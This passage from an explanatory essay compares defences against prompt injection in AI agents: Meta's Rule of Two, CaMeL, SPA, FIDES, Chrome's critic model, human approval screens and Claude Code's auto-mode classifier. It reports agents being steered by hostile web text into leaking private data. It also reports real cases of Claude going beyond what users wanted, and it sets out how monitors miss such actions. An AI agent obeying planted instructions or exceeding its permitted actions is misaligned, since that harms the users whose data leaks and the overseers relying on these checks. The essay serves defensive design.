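Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this separation a general rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's trifecta, but its third property is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a file, which can do harm without sending data to anyone. If a task needs all three properties, the developer can start a new session with an empty context, have a person supervise the agent, or use some other reliable check. The woman's web session has A and C. Her notes session has B and also A, because the pasted summary came from strangers' pages.

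Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. It could start with web access and no private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the notes. This saves the user from copying the summary by hand. The loss must be permanent because any hostile text the agent read on the web stays in its context.

One objection is that the rule can make a design look safer than it is. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". But an agent with A and B can still give dangerously wrong medical advice, and one with A and C can still send spam. Meta acknowledges in its article that the rule doesn't cover misinformation, spam or the agent's own mistakes.

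It can also be hard to decide whether an agent has a property. The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and holds private information, but Meta counts it as lacking property C because it asks the user to confirm bookings and opens only addresses that trusted sources returned. If an attacker can get pages into those sources, the assistant may still leak data, as Claude did in the Memory Heist.

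The vendor Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval works poorly for background tasks. The rule is still a good first check because a developer can apply it before writing any code, but it doesn't help much with tasks that need all three properties.

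### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Suppose the woman wants the assistant to compare an article with her file and email the result to her doctor. Splitting the work between two sessions doesn't allow this, because the session with the file can't send email. Two stricter designs do allow it, by separating parts of a single agent.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described the first, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain what CaMeL adds. For the woman's request, it would work roughly like this:

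1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the article, opens the medical file, has the quarantined model compare them, and emails the result to her doctor.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The quarantined model reads the article and the file, and returns a comparison.
3. The software attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may receive it. The comparison keeps the restrictions on the medical file.
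4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy for that tool. It sends the email only if the doctor may receive the comparison.

Even if the article contains an instruction to send the file to a stranger, the program has no step that sends it, and the model that read the instruction can't add one.

A fixed plan can still go wrong if it takes an important value from untrusted text. If she asked the assistant to write to "the specialist named in the article", the article's author would choose the recipient. A policy can require that recipients come from a trusted source, but someone has to write a correct policy for every tool. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's security depends on those policies.

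Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found gaps in CaMeL's record-keeping. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes the change. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the variable stays public even though it now reveals the balance. They also found that CaMeL's retry mechanism sits outside the tracked part of the system. Each attempt can reveal whether the policy blocked it, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. A hostile page would probably struggle to use either gap, because the model that writes the program never reads the page, but the gaps mean CaMeL's protection is not a mathematical guarantee.

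The policies also block a lot of useful work. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They tested their own agent only on the banking tasks. With its checks on throughout, it completed about as many as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. Its security proofs are computer-checked.

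Girrens and Wang extend the fixed plan to agents that store material between requests. Such an agent might save a hostile invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, when the user refers to "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their design, SPA, gives the planner a description of each stored item but not its contents, and the item keeps its security label. Attack success fell to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2 per cent on a version with linked requests. Turning on the flow checks lowered task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on the linked version. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks in which an important action depended on outside data, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

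### FIDES: labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft's researchers. The planner chooses each step after seeing the previous result, instead of fixing everything in advance, but the software hides the risky parts of that result.

Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people who could read every source may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without any attacker. Priya has emailed Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed Alex too. If Alex's agent reads both messages and drafts a reply, the permitted readers are:

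{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and gives the planner a placeholder called a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. For example, to decide whether an email asks for a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that untrusted data did not influence the choice of an important action, and that everyone who would receive the data being sent is on that data's list of readers. In the woman's case, the comparison could go to her doctor if she had listed the doctor as a reader of her file, but not into a web address, because the site's owner is not on the list.

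Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the data let the agent finish more tasks while the checks were on.

| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
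|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84 per cent of tasks, the same agent with checks completed 42 per cent, and FIDES completed 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Current models would probably do better still, because many failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. But they could not complete tasks that the checks block on purpose, such as reading a file and making the payments it lists.

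The zero is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. In a real office, someone has to decide in advance which data strangers can influence, and an attacker can exploit any such data that is wrongly labelled as trusted.

### What still passes between the parts

All these designs let some information cross from the untrusted side, because otherwise the web reading would be useless. A summary is the riskiest form for that information to take, since free text can hold anything. Rahman and Kim split an agent this way and it leaked nothing, but a hostile page can still change what a summary contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

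Narrower answers leave less room for manipulation. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight carries three. Such answers can still be wrong, but they can't contain an instruction. The woman could ask her web session for a short table of doses, interactions and conditions that rule the treatment out, and check each entry against the source.

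The agent's choices can also leak information. FIDES tracks the data in a request but not the reason the agent made it, so a site's owner could still learn something from which public page the agent opened. Costa and colleagues accept this leak. Preventing it would require forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The two-session design avoids the problem as long as she writes the questions herself, because no model that has read her file decides which pages to open.

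### Products that use these ideas

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is available to developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a bug report that anyone could have written and then opens a private settings file. FIDES blocks the agent from posting a public comment because the context now contains private data.

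In this release, if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption for a web page or a medical file. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text, so a long task can lose access to most of its tools. Microsoft has also added experimental FIDES support to GitHub's command-line coding agent, but it doesn't yet cover every tool.

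Google's Chrome browser borrows from CaMeL more loosely. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the planning model still reads web pages, so a hostile page can mislead it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a page can't easily mislead both models. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for a task, restricts any web address the model writes to known public addresses, and asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, including medical ones.

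When Chrome's critic rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback and the planner tries again. Girrens and Wang leave this feedback out of SPA because a misled planner could keep revising a bad plan until it passed. Chrome's approach should interrupt fewer legitimate tasks, but it is hard to compare with the research designs because Parker gives no figures for attacks or task completion.

### What a person needs to see before approving

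For tasks that fit none of these designs, the usual fallback is to ask the user to approve each outbound request. This works only if users can tell a bad request from a good one, and they often can't from the request alone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows what went into the file.

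They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
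| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of organising it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they probably expected more trouble than a user at work would.

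For the woman's assistant, a useful screen would show the full address or recipient, the exact text to be sent, which of her files it came from, and her original request. The software should take these details from its own records, because a misled agent may describe the action wrongly.

### How habit weakens approval

Anthropic ran a larger test of attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

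Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and some of the commands were dangerous for reasons other than sending data out. But the pattern is similar in ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

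Some users give up on reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

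Software that learns from past approvals can make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations watch for this by checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and that they give reviewers a break when they miss planted test requests.

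Asking the user to approve every page the assistant opens is a poor safeguard, because one afternoon of research could produce more than 50 requests. Approval makes more sense for a single email to a doctor, because the user can read the whole message before the assistant sends it.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier called auto mode, doesn't get tired as people do. In the same study, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

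Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Instructions on a hostile page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, nor can a misled agent's explanations influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. A later round of outside testing reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12 to 7 per cent.

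In a separate test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time.

The classifier's limited input is a disadvantage when the agent handles private notes. The classifier isn't given the medical file, so it can't compare an outgoing address with the file's contents, and the name of a medicine could look like an ordinary search term. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from.

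Software that tracks where data came from could supply the missing information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for their approval screen. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and when it blocked actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. Even so, 5 per cent is too high for a medical file if a fixed rule could have blocked the request.

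### Two sessions for the medical-notes assistant

The woman asks about the new treatment in a web session with memory off and no connected files, mail or calendar. A separate account is safer if she can't turn memory off completely. She keeps her questions general, such as who should avoid the treatment and which medicines interact with it. The sites' operators may learn that someone is interested in the treatment, but the session can't leak her name or diagnosis because it doesn't contain them.

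She saves the answer as text, along with the addresses of its sources. In the notes session, she turns off web access, outside images, sending, sharing and memory, then uploads the saved answer and the relevant pages of her file. If the assistant finds a possible conflict, she checks it against the original source in her own browser. She types the source's address or uses the one she saved, and doesn't click links in the notes session's answer.

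| Task | With two sessions |
|---|---|
| Check a treatment against her file | Works well |
| Understand a term in her test results | Works, if she asks about the term and leaves out her results |
| Find a clinical trial that fits her history | Works partly, by collecting a broad list first and narrowing it in the notes session |
| Watch for safety warnings about her medicines | Works partly, but a full list of medicines could reveal her illness |
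| Book an appointment online | Doesn't work, because the booking site needs her details |
| Answer new mail automatically | Doesn't work, because the mailbox mixes private data with strangers' text and each reply sends something out |

The clinical trial is the hardest case. A good search would follow up each result with questions about her age, earlier treatments and test results, and each question would reveal something about her to a website. With two sessions, she may have to collect 40 trials to find the three that fit.

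For the last two tasks, she can have the notes session prepare the text and then make the booking or send the reply herself, which takes a few minutes each time. An assistant that answers her mail while she sleeps would need a system like CaMeL or FIDES, with correct labels and a short list of permitted recipients. Even then, it would still block some replies she wanted sent.
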